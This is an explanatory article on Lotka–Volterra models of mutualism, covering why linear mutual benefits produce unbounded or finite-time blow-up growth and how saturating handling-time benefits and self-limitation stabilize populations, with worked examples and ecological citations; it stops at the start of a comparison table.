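# Why Lotka–Volterra mutualism grows without limit and how saturating benefits stabilize it

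## Populations, growth rates and stable equilibria

Mutualism is an interaction in which each of two populations raises the other's growth, as with flowering plants and their pollinators, or corals and the algae that live inside them. Ecologists describe such pairs with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which they also use, with different signs, for competitors and for predators and prey. In the simplest version for mutualism, both populations can grow to infinity, an outcome that the theoretical ecologist Robert May mocked in 1976 as an "orgy of mutual benefaction". Real populations of bees and flowers don't grow forever, so the equations must leave out some limit on growth.

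Courgettes and buff-tailed bumblebees are a good first example of mutualism. Knapp, Becher and colleagues (2018) studied the two in Cornish fields in *Bombus terrestris in a mass‐flowering pollinator‐dependent crop*. The bee gains nectar, and the plant gains pollination, which raises its yield by 39% according to earlier work that they cite. Wild colonies are hard to count, so the team estimated the nectar's effect on bee numbers with a simulation that follows individual bees through maps of 14 real landscapes. After eleven simulated years, landscapes with early-flowering courgette held about 425 more hibernating queens than the same landscapes without the crop. Late-flowering courgette, which misses the bees' busiest weeks, brought no such gain. Colonies also need protein, which they were getting from other flowers, since none of the 394 pollen loads that the team took from returning bees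 contained courgette pollen. Farmers decide how many courgettes to sow, so only the bee's numbers respond freely, whereas both populations do in the equations.

### One population on its own

The per-capita growth rate of a population is its growth rate divided by its size, or births minus deaths per individual. If this rate has a constant value r, a population of density N grows as

dN/dt = rN

and the growth is exponential: the more individuals there are, the faster their number rises, without end.

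Crowding usually spoils this. *Density-dependent growth*, a chapter of an online ecology textbook, plots counts of song sparrows from 1966 to 2003. In years with few sparrows the population tended to grow, and in years with many it tended to shrink. The cause might be a shortage of territories or of seeds and insects; the counts alone cannot settle it. A modeller can still put the pattern into the equation by letting the per-capita growth rate fall in a straight line as density rises:

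dN/dt = N(r − sN)

This is logistic growth, which Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in 1838. The self-limitation coefficient s is the amount by which the per-capita growth rate falls for each unit of the population's own density. Growth stops when sN equals r, at the density K = r/s, called the carrying capacity.

In this example, r = 1 and s = 0.001, so K = 1,000. The population starts with one individual, which the equation assumes can reproduce alone.

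| Time | Exponential growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 55 | 52 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 523 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 957 |
| 14 | 1,202,604 | 999 |

The two columns barely differ for the first few time units, because crowding has little effect on growth until the population is larger. The numbers are also less specific to this example than they look, because any logistic population has r = s = 1 and a carrying capacity of 1 when density is measured in multiples of K and time in units of 1/r.

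In *Ecological theory of mutualism*, a review of ninety years of models, Hale and Valdovinos (2021) reserve "carrying capacity" for the density that a population reaches without its partner. Knapp and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the larger number of queens that a landscape can hold when it contains courgettes. The strict sense is more useful here because it separates what a population can do alone from what the partner adds.

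An equilibrium is a density at which growth is zero, and the logistic equation has two, N = 0 and N = K. K is stable because the population returns to it after a small disturbance. With r = 1 and K = 1,000, a population of 990 grows at 9.9 individuals per unit of time, and one of 1,010 shrinks at 10.1. Near K the gap shrinks exponentially at rate r, so a shortfall of 10 falls to about 3.7 after one time unit. Zero is unstable because, although an empty habitat stays empty, a single founder is enough to start the growth shown in the table.

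### Adding a second population

Now let each population's per-capita growth rate also depend on how many of the other there are:

dN1/dt = N1(r1 − s1N1 + b12N2)

dN2/dt = N2(r2 − s2N2 + b21N1)

Here b12 is the effect of each unit of population 2 on population 1, and b21 is the effect in the other direction. Their signs determine the type of interaction. If both are negative, the populations compete. If one is negative and the other positive, the population with the positive sign benefits at the other's expense, as a predator or parasite does. If both are positive, the interaction is a mutualism, and b is the benefit strength, the amount each unit of partner density adds to the per-capita growth rate.

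A single number for "benefit" doesn't distinguish between the many ways that partners help each other. Hale and Valdovinos list food, shelter, the removal of parasites, protection from predators and help with digestion among these benefits. They also note that the net effect of one species on another can change sign with circumstances, whereas the equations above assume that the sign is fixed.

A graph with one density on each axis and the nullclines marked helps show where two such populations settle. A population's nullcline is the set of densities at which that population neither grows nor shrinks. The University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1* (2023) gives an easy example, competition between red and grey squirrels, using illustrative values rather than field measurements. Both species have r = 3 and s = 1. Each unit of greys lowers the reds' per-capita growth rate by 0.5,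 and each unit of reds lowers the greys' by 0.75.

R is the density of reds and G is the density of greys. The reds stop growing where 3 − R − 0.5G = 0. On a graph with R along the bottom, this is a straight line from R = 3, where there are no greys, up to G = 6, where there are no reds. The greys stop growing where 3 − G − 0.75R = 0, a line from G = 3 down to R = 4. Where the lines cross, neither density changes. Solving the two equations gives R = 2.4 and G = 1.2, both less than the 3 that either species would reach alone.

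The axes are also nullclines, because a species with no members cannot grow. They add three more equilibria: no squirrels, reds alone at 3, and greys alone at 3.

Each species grows when the densities lie on the low side of its own nullcline and shrinks when they lie on the high side. The only difference for two mutualists is that both nullclines slope upwards, because a population with more partners can reach a higher density before it stops growing. With r = s = 1 and equal benefit strength b, the first population's nullcline is N1 = 1 + bN2.

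### Testing whether an equilibrium is stable

A crossing point is an equilibrium, but it may be as precarious as the empty habitat was. With one population the test was to nudge the density and see which way the growth rate moved. With two, a nudge to either density moves both growth rates, so there are four responses to record. The table that holds them is the Jacobian matrix. Where both populations are present at equilibrium its entries are simple: −s1N1 and b12N1 in the first row, b21N2 and −s2N2 in the second, with N1 and N2 at their equilibrium values. For the squirrels that gives:

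| | Per extra unit of reds | Per extra unit of greys |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the reds' growth rate | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Change in the greys' growth rate | −0.9 | −1.2 |

A small disturbance moves the red and grey squirrel populations away from equilibrium, and the ratio between the two deviations usually changes over time. For example, an excess of reds soon causes a shortage of greys. Two kinds of disturbance, though, keep the same ratio and only grow or shrink, each at its own constant rate. These rates are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Any small disturbance is a combination of these two kinds, so if both rates are negative, every small disturbance dies away.

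The arithmetic needs two quantities. The trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal, −2.4 − 1.2 = −3.6. The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, 2.88 − 1.08 = 1.8. The eigenvalues are then

(trace ± √(trace² − 4 × determinant)) / 2 = (−3.6 ± 2.4) / 2

which comes to −0.6 and −3. Both are negative, so the squirrels' equilibrium is stable.

The fast rate applies to a disturbance that adds two reds for every grey. Both species are then more crowded, and only 5% of the excess is left after one time unit. The slow rate applies to a disturbance that replaces two reds with three greys. This leaves overall crowding much the same, so the populations return to equilibrium slowly, and 55% of the disturbance remains after one time unit.

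Stability can be checked without computing eigenvalues, since an equilibrium of two populations is stable only when its Jacobian has both a negative trace and a positive determinant. *Direct competition and mutualism*, from the same textbook as the sparrows, at one point mistakenly treats a Jacobian full of negative entries as a sign of stability. In a later example in the chapter, each species harms the other slightly more than it harms itself, with coefficients of 0.011 against 0.010. All four entries are negative, yet one eigenvalue is +0.048, so the equilibrium is a saddle. It attracts the populations from some directions and repels them in others, and eventually one species drives out the other. Britain's actual squirrels look more like this than like the stable example, with greys spreading and reds retreating, though the squirrelpox virus has also played a large part.

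Eigenvalues can also have an imaginary part. LibreTexts' *A phase space example* gives the pair −0.5 ± 1.118i. The real part still determines stability, and because it is negative here, the equilibrium is stable. The imaginary part means that the populations circle the equilibrium as they approach it. In a two-species model, circling requires the species to have effects of opposite sign on each other, as predator and prey do. When both species help each other, or both harm each other, the quantity under the square root in the eigenvalue formula cannot be negative, so the populations return to a stable equilibrium without circling.

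The test is local, so it covers only small disturbances. A large disturbance can move the two populations into a region of the graph where they behave quite differently.

### How benefit depends on density, and who can live alone

So far each extra partner has brought the same benefit as the last. The curve that relates the benefit received to the density of the population that provides it is the functional response, a term that comes from the study of how much predators eat as prey become more common. The ecologist C. S. Holling sorted these curves into types in 1959, and two of them matter here. In the linear response, type I, the benefit is b12N2, and doubling the partners always doubles it. In the saturating response, type II, the benefit levels off at a ceiling. A common way to write it is

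b12N2 / (1 + hN2)

where h is a constant that sets how early the curve bends. When partners are rare, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and the two types agree, so b keeps its meaning as the benefit strength. When partners are abundant, the benefit approaches b12/h and goes no higher. With b12 = 0.5 and h = 0.1, a partner density of 1 adds 0.45 to the per-capita growth rate, a density of 10 adds 2.5, and a density of 100 adds 4.5, just short of the ceiling of 5. The linear response would have added 50 at that last density.

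Courgette flowers in Cornwall are a field example of such a ceiling. Knapp and colleagues found that each stigma, the part that receives pollen, held an average of 4,749 pollen grains by late morning. Pumpkin, a close relative, needs only about 1,200 for the fullest fruit set, and 97% of the courgette flowers the team followed set fruit, so more bees could hardly have improved the result. The benefit to a fruit-eating animal can saturate too. *Mutualisms*, another chapter of the online textbook, uses type II curves both for the fruit an animal eats as fruit becomes common and for the seeds a plant gets dispersed as animals become common.

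A facultative mutualist can persist without its partner, so its r in the equations is positive, while an obligate mutualist cannot, so its r is zero or negative. The faba bean is facultative. In *Insect pest damage increases faba bean (Vicia faba) yield components*, Riggi, Raderschall and Lundin (2022) grew it in net cages in a Swedish field, with and without bumblebees, and the plants without bumblebees still produced beans, though 15% less by weight. The yucca and the yucca moth are the standard example of an obligate pair, because neither can reproduce sexually without the other. *Phytophagous insect oviposition shifts in response to probability of flower abortion* describes how the moth pollinates the flower and lays its eggs in the ovary, where the larvae feed on the seeds.

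For an obligate mutualist with a negative r, K = r/s gives a negative carrying capacity, which Hale and Valdovinos treat as a measure of the decline that the partner's help has to overcome. If r1 is −0.5 and the benefit is linear with b12 = 0.25, population 1 declines whenever the partner's density is below 2, regardless of population 1's initial size.

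## The linear model and why it grows without limit

In *Behavior of Mixed Populations and the Problem of Natural Selection*, Gause and Witt (1935) made a linear model of mutualism by taking the equations for two competing species and changing the sign of the interaction from minus to plus. They had a symbiont and its host in mind, and called the relationship "mutual aid". As Hale and Valdovinos recount, Gause and Witt also noticed that the more strongly the two species help each other, the higher the densities at which they settle, until those densities become infinite. They thought infinite populations were obviously unreasonable, and pointed to experiments in small laboratory ecosystems, which suggested that the interaction should weaken as the populations grow.

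Hardly anyone took this up for nearly forty years. Boucher, James and Keeler (1982), in *The Ecology of Mutualism*, suggest this was because mutualism had become associated with the left, and perhaps especially with the anarchist Peter Kropotkin, whose bestseller *Mutual Aid* appeared in 1902. They leave this hypothesis for historians to test. The hypothesis would at least fit Vladimir Kostitzin, whose earlier work inspired Gause and Witt and who had fought in the Russian revolutions of 1905 and 1917.

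Theorists came back to the model in the 1970s. In 1976, May mocked the "orgy of mutual benefaction" and complained that Lotka–Volterra equations are "inadequate for even a first discussion of mutualism" because they tend to produce "silly solutions" with "unbounded exponential growth". As a remedy, he proposed that a minimally realistic model must let at least one of the two benefits saturate. Later authors often misquote "benefaction". *Finite time Blow up in a population model with competitive interference* (2015), for example, has an "orgy of reciprocal benefication".

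### Where two facultative mutualists settle

Both populations stop growing when the bracket in each of their equations is zero, that is, when

s1N1 = r1 + b12N2

s2N2 = r2 + b21N1

Solving these two lines together gives the equilibrium:

N1 = (r1s2 + r2b12) / (s1s2 − b12b21)

N2 = (r2s1 + r1b21) / (s1s2 − b12b21)

For facultative partners r1 and r2 are positive, so the top of each fraction is positive. The densities are therefore positive only if the bottom is positive too:

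b12b21 < s1s2

The same inequality, b12b21 < s1s2, determines whether the equilibrium is stable. The trace of the Jacobian, −s1N1 − s2N2, is always negative, and the determinant, N1N2(s1s2 − b12b21), is positive when the inequality holds. Two facultative mutualists therefore have either a stable coexistence equilibrium or none. Graves, Peckham and Pastor (2006), in *A 2D Differential Equations Model for Mutualism*, call the mutualism weak when b12b21 is below s1s2 and strong when it is above.

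When r = s = 1 and both species benefit with equal strength b, each population settles at a density of 1/(1 − b). This density is 1 without mutualism (b = 0), 2 at b = 0.5, 10 at b = 0.9, and 100 at b = 0.99. When b is 1 or more, there is no positive equilibrium.

On a graph of the two densities, the nullclines are at right angles when b = 0. As b rises, they tilt towards each other and their crossing point moves outwards. At b = 1 the lines are parallel and the crossing point, as Graves and colleagues put it, has "gone off to infinity". For larger b, the formula gives negative densities, which are biologically impossible (both are −2 at b = 1.5).

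There is a simpler way to see what the partner does. If the two populations start equal they stay equal, and each then follows

dN/dt = N(1 − (1 − b)N)

This is logistic growth with a self-limitation coefficient of 1 − b instead of 1. Each partner's help offsets part of the effect of crowding on the other, and all of it when b = 1.

The pair does not recover more slowly from small disturbances as b nears 1. A logistic population recovers at rate r whatever its self-limitation, and r is 1 here throughout. If a disturbance removes 1% of both populations, they recover as fast at b = 0.99 as at b = 0.5. Slow recovery is often a sign that a system is near a tipping point, but here there is no such warning, and the equilibrium populations just keep getting larger as b approaches 1.

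In *Stability in Models of Mutualism* (1979), B. S. Goh showed that if a Lotka–Volterra mutualism has a locally stable equilibrium with all its species present, that equilibrium is also globally stable, so the populations reach it from any starting densities above zero. At b = 0.5, for example, a pair that starts at 0.001 and 1,000 still ends at 2 and 2.

With two species the proof is short. Let N1* and N2* be the equilibrium densities, let x = N1 − N1* and y = N2 − N2*, and consider the quantity

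V = b21(N1 − N1* ln N1) + b12(N2 − N2* ln N2)

V has its only minimum at the equilibrium, and it rises without limit as either population approaches zero or infinity. Differentiating V and substituting the growth equations gives

dV/dt = −b21s1x² + 2b12b21xy − b12s2y²

The middle term can be positive, but when b12b21 is below s1s2, the two negative terms outweigh it everywhere except at equilibrium, where all three are zero. V therefore falls until both populations reach equilibrium.

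### A feedback loop

The condition is easier to understand in Gause and Witt's notation. In place of b12, they used the coefficient α12 = b12/s1, which is the number of extra individuals of population 1 that each individual of population 2 can support. Similarly, α21 = b21/s2.

Suppose population 2 gains one individual. Population 1 can now rise by α12, and that rise allows population 2 to grow by a further α12α21. The product is the gain of the feedback loop, the factor by which a change has grown or shrunk after one trip round:

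gain = b12b21 / (s1s2)

If the gain is below one, each trip adds less than the one before, and the additions have a finite sum. If the gain is one or more, the additions don't shrink, so their sum grows without limit.

In the shared example with b = 0.5, if population 2 is held at its carrying capacity of 1, population 1 settles at 1.5. If population 1 is then held at 1.5, population 2 settles at 1.75. Repeating these steps gives 1.875, 1.9375 and so on, approaching 2. With b = 1, the same steps give 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on without limit. Real populations change at the same time instead of taking turns, but if the steps converge, the populations reach the same end point.

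Self-limitation fails here because crowding and the partner's benefit both increase linearly with density. At b = 1.5, each extra unit of density in both populations lowers an individual's growth rate by 1 through crowding and raises it by 1.5 through the partner. This net gain of 0.5 is the same at a density of ten or ten million, so crowding never offsets the benefit.

The partners need not benefit equally. Suppose population 1 gains a great deal from population 2, with b12 = 4, while population 2 gains little in return, with b21 = 0.2. The gain is 0.8, and the populations settle at 25 and 6. A small change in the weaker benefit has a large effect:

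| b12 | b21 | Gain | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 125 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |

*Mutualisms* uses a simpler rule, which compares each benefit with the recipient's self-limitation and predicts infinite populations when the benefit is larger. This rule works for equal partners, but it would wrongly predict unlimited growth for the pair that settles at 25 and 6, because one partner's benefit (4) is larger than its self-limitation (1).

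Comparing one b with one s doesn't work in general, because the result depends on the units. If an ecologist counts bees in hundreds, each unit of bees brings the plant a hundred times the benefit, while the plant's self-limitation stays the same. But the bees' self-limitation per unit also becomes a hundred times larger, so the gain doesn't change.

The loop also explains why May required only one benefit to saturate. Suppose both benefit strengths are 1.5, but population 1 can never receive a benefit of more than 3, perhaps because its pollinators need time to handle each flower. Population 1 can never settle above 1 + 3 = 4, so population 2 can never settle above 1 + 1.5 × 4 = 7. A ceiling on either benefit is enough to break the loop, provided that both populations still limit themselves. Crowding that gets steeper at high density can also stop unlimited growth, even when the benefits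 are linear.

### Faster than exponential

May called the runaway growth exponential, and *Mutualisms* also likens it to exponential growth. In the shared example, growth is exactly exponential only when the benefit strength b is 1 and the two populations start equal. Crowding and benefit then cancel, leaving dN/dt = N. If the populations start unequal at b = 1, the larger one may shrink at first, but their ratio approaches one and both approach an exponential curve.

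Above b = 1 the per-capita growth rate itself rises with density. At b = 1.5, two equal populations follow

dN/dt = N(1 + 0.5N)

This is easiest to solve for u = 1/N, which reaches zero when N reaches infinity. Dividing the equation by −N² gives

du/dt = −u − 0.5

If both populations start at 0.1, then u starts at 10, and the solution is

u = 10.5e^(−t) − 0.5

This is zero when e^t = 21, so the densities reach infinity at t = ln 21, or about 3.04, which is called a finite-time blow-up. The next table shows both populations over time, starting from a density of 0.1, at three benefit strengths.

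| Time | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 2.01 | 43.9 |
| 3.04 | 1.05 | 2.09 | 441 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 14.8 | no solution |

With exponential growth at rate 1, the population doubles every 0.69 time units. In the last column, the doublings come faster and faster. As t approaches 3.04, the density doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it doubles infinitely many times before then, and the equations have no solution after that time.

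For any equal pair with b above s and a positive r, starting at density N0, the same steps give the time of blow-up:

T = (1/r) ln(1 + r / ((b − s)N0))

A smaller start delays the blow-up without preventing it. Two populations that start at 0.001 instead of 0.1 reach infinity at about 7.6.

A simulation can miss this blow-up. The simplest numerical method calculates the growth rate, moves forward by a fixed time step and repeats. With steps of 0.5, it gives 3.2 for both populations at t = 3.5, when the true solution has already become infinite. *Finite time Blow up in a population model with competitive interference* cites earlier work showing that fixed-step methods fail to find the time of blow-up. The paper garbles May's phrase, but it is right that strong mutualists can reach infinity in finite time despite being self-limited.

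The blow-up also happens when the two populations start at different sizes. *The integration of three-dimensional Lotka–Volterra systems* (Maier, 2012) gives an exact solution for two unequal populations with s = 0.25 and b = 0.75, a gain of 9. Maier first set r to zero, so that neither population would grow without the other. Both still reach infinity in finite time, and their ratio approaches one as they grow.

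Maier attributes the divergence to the strong mutualism and says a positive r plays a minor part in causing it. I​t is fair to call r minor in determining whether the populations diverge, but it considerably affects how soon they do. With Maier's values of s and b, two populations that start at 0.1 reach infinity in 20 time units if r = 0 and in 3.04 if r = 1.

When the benefits are unequal, the densities approach some other fixed ratio. LibreTexts' *Quasi-species* describes how the two equations then reduce, in effect, to the equation of a single population that grows faster than exponentially. For example, with benefits of 4 and 0.3, there are eventually about 3.8 individuals of population 1 for each individual of population 2, and at that ratio both populations have the same per-capita growth rate. The textbook suggests that two such species might merge in nature too, as the partners in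 a lichen have. The mathematics is weak evidence for that, because the equations reduce in the same way for any two facultative partners with a gain above one, including species that never touch.

Exponential growth is thus a borderline case. LibreTexts' *Dynamics of two Interacting Species* calls it "an infinitely fine dividing line" between populations that level off and populations that accelerate. Benefit strengths measured in nature would almost never fall exactly on that line, so a linear model fitted to real mutualists will nearly always predict either a finite equilibrium or, if the partners can begin to grow, infinite density by a particular date. The textbook says that space, predation or disease should stop the growth before then, but the equations include none of these.

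### When one or both partners are obligate

The argument so far has assumed that each population can live alone. Gause and Witt's version of the equations applies only to such populations because it requires a positive carrying capacity. John Vandermeer and Douglas Boucher worked out the obligate cases in 1978 by letting r be negative, and Graves and colleagues later mapped how the outcome changes as r1 and r2 vary. The table gives the outcomes when both populations are present at the start.

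| Partners | Gain below one | Gain above one |
|---|---|---|
| Both facultative | Stable equilibrium | Unbounded growth |
| One facultative, one obligate | Stable equilibrium if the facultative partner's carrying capacity can support the obligate one; otherwise the obligate one dies out | Unbounded growth if that carrying capacity is enough; otherwise unbounded growth above a threshold, and loss of the obligate partner below it |
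| Both obligate | Both die out | Unbounded growth above a threshold, extinction of both below it |

An obligate species can thus coexist stably with a facultative one. Suppose that r1 = 1, r2 = −0.4 and both benefit strengths are 0.5. At its carrying capacity of 1, population 1 adds 0.5 to the growth rate of population 2, which outweighs the −0.4. The populations settle at about 1.07 and 0.13. If r2 were −0.6, population 2 would die out and population 1 would stay at 1.

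Two obligate partners have no such luck. Let r = −1 for both and b = 1.5. The equations have an equilibrium where both densities are 2, but it is a saddle. If both start at 1.9, they die out. If both start at 2.1, they reach infinity, by coincidence at t = 3.04 again. With b below 1 they die out from any start. (One figure caption in Hale and Valdovinos swaps the outcomes for weak and strong obligate pairs, though their text has them right.)

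Graves and colleagues point out that the linear model can produce a threshold or a stable equilibrium, but never both with the same parameter values. This may be a worse fault than predicting infinite populations. A model of yuccas and yucca moths needs both, because the pair should collapse if it becomes too rare, yet the two species live together at ordinary densities. In the linear model, two obligate partners must either go extinct or grow without limit, whatever the values of r, s and b.

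### Does unbounded growth mean persistence?

According to Hale and Valdovinos, Vandermeer and Boucher still considered unbounded growth ecologically relevant because it shows that both species persist. They argued that whether species persist or die out is a more useful question for a biologist than whether they return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Boucher and colleagues went further in 1982, concluding that the usual criteria for stability are "probably irrelevant to existence in the real world". They were writing partly against May's earlier claim that mutualism destabilises whole communities.

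Populations can persist without a stable equilibrium, sometimes fluctuating for centuries, and a species that increases whenever it becomes rare is in little danger from small disturbances. The linear model is also most believable when populations are small, because a saturating benefit is nearly linear at low density. If the model shows a rare population increasing, a ceiling that takes effect only at high density won't change that.

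This result adds little for two facultative partners, though, because each has a positive r and can therefore persist alone, which the modeller assumed before adding any mutualism. The claim that strong mutualists persist "indefinitely", which Boucher and colleagues also make, isn't literally true of this model. At b = 1.5, the densities of the two populations in the table are undefined after t = 3.04.

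For obligate partners, the linear model's unlimited growth can be misleading about whether they persist. In the earlier example, with r = −1 and b = 1.5, both populations grow without limit whenever both start above 2. If the benefit to each partner instead saturates as bN/(1 + hN), the outcome depends on h. With h = 0.01, the argument of Vandermeer and Boucher holds up well, because the threshold rises only to 2.13 and populations that start above it settle at about 47. With h = 0.1, the only equilibrium is zero, and both populations die out from every starting density.

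The ceiling on the benefit in that last case is 15, five times what each partner receives at the linear model's threshold, but the benefit falls below the straight line long before it reaches the ceiling. At a density of 2, each partner receives 2.5 instead of the 3 it needs to offset its own decline and crowding. At every higher density, decline and crowding still take away more than the partner adds. Whether an obligate pair survives can therefore depend on how soon the benefit starts to level off.

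## Pollinators with limited handling time

When May called in 1976 for a benefit that levels off, ecologists had not agreed on why it should. According to Hale and Valdovinos, the limit in most saturating models of the next few years was attributed to unspecified environmental constraints. In 1989 the ecologist David Wright borrowed a more specific explanation from research on predators. An animal that feeds on what its partner provides needs time to handle each item, which limits how many it can use in a day.

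### A forager's time budget

Suppose a bee has a handling time of 10 seconds, the time it takes to land on a flower, drink and leave. If flowers are sparse and it needs 90 seconds to find each one, it makes 36 visits an hour. With ten times as many flowers, the search takes 9 seconds and the bee makes 189 visits an hour, only about five times the earlier rate. Another tenfold increase in flowers cuts the search to 0.9 seconds and raises the rate to 330. Even with no searching at all, the bee could not make more than 360 visits an hour.

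To put this in symbols, let N be the density of plants, and let a be the bee's search rate, so that it finds aN flowers per unit of time spent searching. Each visit then costs 1/(aN) in searching plus a handling time τ, and the number of visits per unit of time is

1 / (1/(aN) + τ) = aN / (1 + aτN)

If each visit adds an amount e to the bee's per-capita growth rate, the benefit is

eaN / (1 + aτN)

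This is the type II curve, with benefit strength b = ea and bending constant h = aτ. Its ceiling is b/h = e/τ, the gain per visit divided by the time per visit. Because the search rate a cancels, a bee that finds flowers twice as fast has the same ceiling but gets near it at half the flower density.

Wright gave both partners a benefit of this kind and kept the rest of the Lotka–Volterra model:

dN1/dt = N1(r1 − s1N1 + b12N2 / (1 + h1N2))

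dN2/dt = N2(r2 − s2N2 + b21N1 / (1 + h2N1))

The time budget justifies a saturating benefit only for the bee. If the number of bees doubles and the number of plants stays the same, the plants receive twice as many visits, however long each visit takes. For the plant's benefit to level off as bees increase, something else has to run out, such as unfertilised ovules. The Cornish courgettes had far more pollen than they needed, which suggests that this happens. But the plant's saturation is a separate assumption, and a modeller can reject it while accepting the argument about handling time.

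### The runaway pair settles down

In the linear model, two partners with r = s = 1 and b = 1.5 reached infinity at time 3.04 from a starting density of 0.1. If each instead receives a benefit of 1.5N/(1 + 0.5N) rather than 1.5N, where N is its partner's density, the benefit has a ceiling of 1.5/0.5 = 3 and reaches half of that at N = 2.

Two equal populations stop growing when

1 − N + 1.5N / (1 + 0.5N) = 0

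Multiplying through by 1 + 0.5N and rearranging gives N² − 2N − 2 = 0, whose only positive solution is N = 1 + √3, or about 2.73.

| Time | Linear benefit | Saturating benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 43.9 | 1.96 |
| 3.04 | 441 | 2.00 |
| 5 | no solution | 2.71 |

The two models give nearly the same predictions for the first time unit, which makes it hard in practice to fit either of them to a young population.

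The stability test is the same as for the linear model, except that the slope of the benefit curve replaces b. At partner density N the slope is b/(1 + hN)², which falls from 1.5 at N = 0 to 0.27 at the equilibrium density of 2.73. The diagonal entries of the Jacobian are both −2.73, and the off-diagonal entries are both 2.73 × 0.27, or about 0.73. The eigenvalues are −2.73 ± 0.73, or about −2.0 and −3.5. The equilibrium is stable because both are negative.

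The gain of the feedback loop falls from 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 when both populations are rare to 0.07 at the equilibrium, because each additional individual benefits the other species less as the populations grow.

With a benefit of at most 3, a population above 1 + 3 = 4 shrinks, however many partners it has. In general this upper limit on density is

(r + b/h) / s

Arithmetic shows that both populations approach 2.73 from any starting densities above zero. Neither can stay above 4, so each eventually receives a benefit of at most 1.5 × 4/(1 + 2) = 2 and cannot stay above 3. Repeating the step with both below 3 lowers the limit to 2.8, then to 2.75, and so on. Each population also grows whenever it is below 1, even without help. Once both have reached 1, each receives a benefit of at least 1 and must climb towards 2, then 2.5, then 2.67. Both sequences of limits converge on 2.73, so the populations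 do too.

A finite limit can still be a very distant one. With b kept at 1.5, a shorter handling time has this effect:

| h | Ceiling on the benefit | Upper limit on density | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 16 | 7.36 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 151 | 52.9 |

Each population would reach a density of 1 on its own. If mutualism multiplies this by 53 in a model, the equilibrium is mathematically stable, but an ecologist would probably look for another limit that takes effect first.

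### One saturating partner is enough

May required only one of the two benefits to saturate, which matters for bees and flowers because the time budget gives a ceiling only to the bee. Let population 1 be the bee, with the same saturating benefit as before, and let population 2 be a plant that gains 1.5 from every unit of bees without limit. The equilibrium conditions are

N1 = 1 + 1.5N2 / (1 + 0.5N2)

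N2 = 1 + 1.5N1

Substituting the second into the first gives N1² − 2N1 − 4 = 0, so the bee settles at 1 + √5, or about 3.24, and the plant at about 5.85. The equilibrium is stable because both eigenvalues, −2.4 and −6.7, are negative. In the general models that Hale and Valdovinos compare, a partner with linear benefits and ordinary self-limitation also coexists stably with a partner whose benefits saturate.

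The plant population ends up larger than the bee population, and larger than it was when both benefits saturated, because only the number of bees limits its benefit. If the plant's benefit strength were 15 instead of 1.5, the bees would settle at 3.9 and the plants at 59.5. The partner whose benefit doesn't saturate can therefore become very abundant, though still finite. A linear benefit probably overstates what real plants gain, because a larger plant population has to share the bees' visits.

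### Saturation without self-limitation

All of these results depend on the term −sN as well as on the ceiling. Take the pair in which both benefits saturate and remove self-limitation from both:

dN/dt = N(1 + 1.5N / (1 + 0.5N))

As the populations grow, the benefit approaches 3 and the per-capita growth rate rises toward 4 and never falls. From a starting density of 0.1, the populations reach 77 at time 3 and about 225,000 at time 5, by which point they double every 0.17 time units. Capping the benefit prevents the populations from reaching infinity in finite time, but they still grow exponentially without limit.

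For both populations to level off, each needs some limit on its growth that depends on its own density. If population 1 keeps its self-limitation and population 2 loses it, population 1 levels off just below 4, while population 2 keeps growing at a per-capita rate that approaches 3.

Even very weak crowding can stop the growth. With s = 0.01 for both partners, the upper limit is 4/0.01 = 400, and each population settles at about 399. Because the benefit has a ceiling, crowding that keeps increasing with density must eventually exceed it.

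Johnson and Amarasekare (2013) point out that in models like Wright's, population growth is limited by competition within a species for "background resources", which the equations treat separately from the mutualism. For bees, these might be nest sites. Handling time therefore explains why more flowers stop helping each bee, but not why the bee population stops growing, which the modeller assumed by including s. Hale and Valdovinos similarly complain that most models of this type include a self-limitation term without discussing it.

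### Thresholds for obligate partners

With saturating benefits, two obligate partners can have both a threshold and a stable equilibrium. García-Algarra, Galeano and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions*, with r = −0.1 and s = 0.001 for both species, a search rate of 0.066, a handling time of 1 and a gain per visit of 0.2. Setting the growth of two equal populations to zero gives a threshold at about 26 and a stable equilibrium at about 59. If both start at 25, they die out, but if both start at 27, they grow to about 59.

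When the populations start at different densities, the threshold is a curve on the graph, and even an abundant species can start on the side that leads to extinction. Suppose population 1 starts at 100 and population 2 at 3. Population 2 grows at first, by about 7% per time unit, because it has plenty of partners. But it is too rare to support population 1, which falls so fast that both eventually disappear. Adding 17 to population 2 at the start would save both, but adding 17 to population 1 would save neither. Hale and Valdovinos conclude that conservation managers may have to rescue a declining abundant species by adding more of its rare partner, even though the partner seems to be recovering.

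García-Algarra and colleagues report that they found these values only after considerable tuning, and that Wright's model combines a threshold with stable coexistence only in a very limited region of parameters. They use this as an argument for a model of their own. The difficulty seems exaggerated. For equal obligate partners whose numbers decline at rate m when alone, both equilibria exist whenever

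√b > √(mh) + √s

With the other values unchanged, the gain per visit has to be above 0.193. The value used, 0.2, is only just enough, but every larger value also works. At 0.4, the threshold falls to 5.4 and the stable density rises to 279.

### A curve that levels off sooner

Handling time leads to one particular curve, and Graves and colleagues derived another from more abstract assumptions. They supposed that each species has a maximum per-capita growth rate, and that each small increase in partners closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the current rate and that maximum. If r0 is the growth rate without partners and rmax the maximum, the rate with N partners is

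r0 + (rmax − r0)(1 − e^(−kN))

where k sets how quickly the gap closes. The benefit strength when partners are rare is k(rmax − r0), and the upper limit on density is rmax/s.

To compare the exponential benefit with Wright's curve, let both start with a slope of 1.5 and level off at 3. The exponential benefit is then 3(1 − e^(−0.5N)).

| Partner density | Type II benefit | Exponential benefit |
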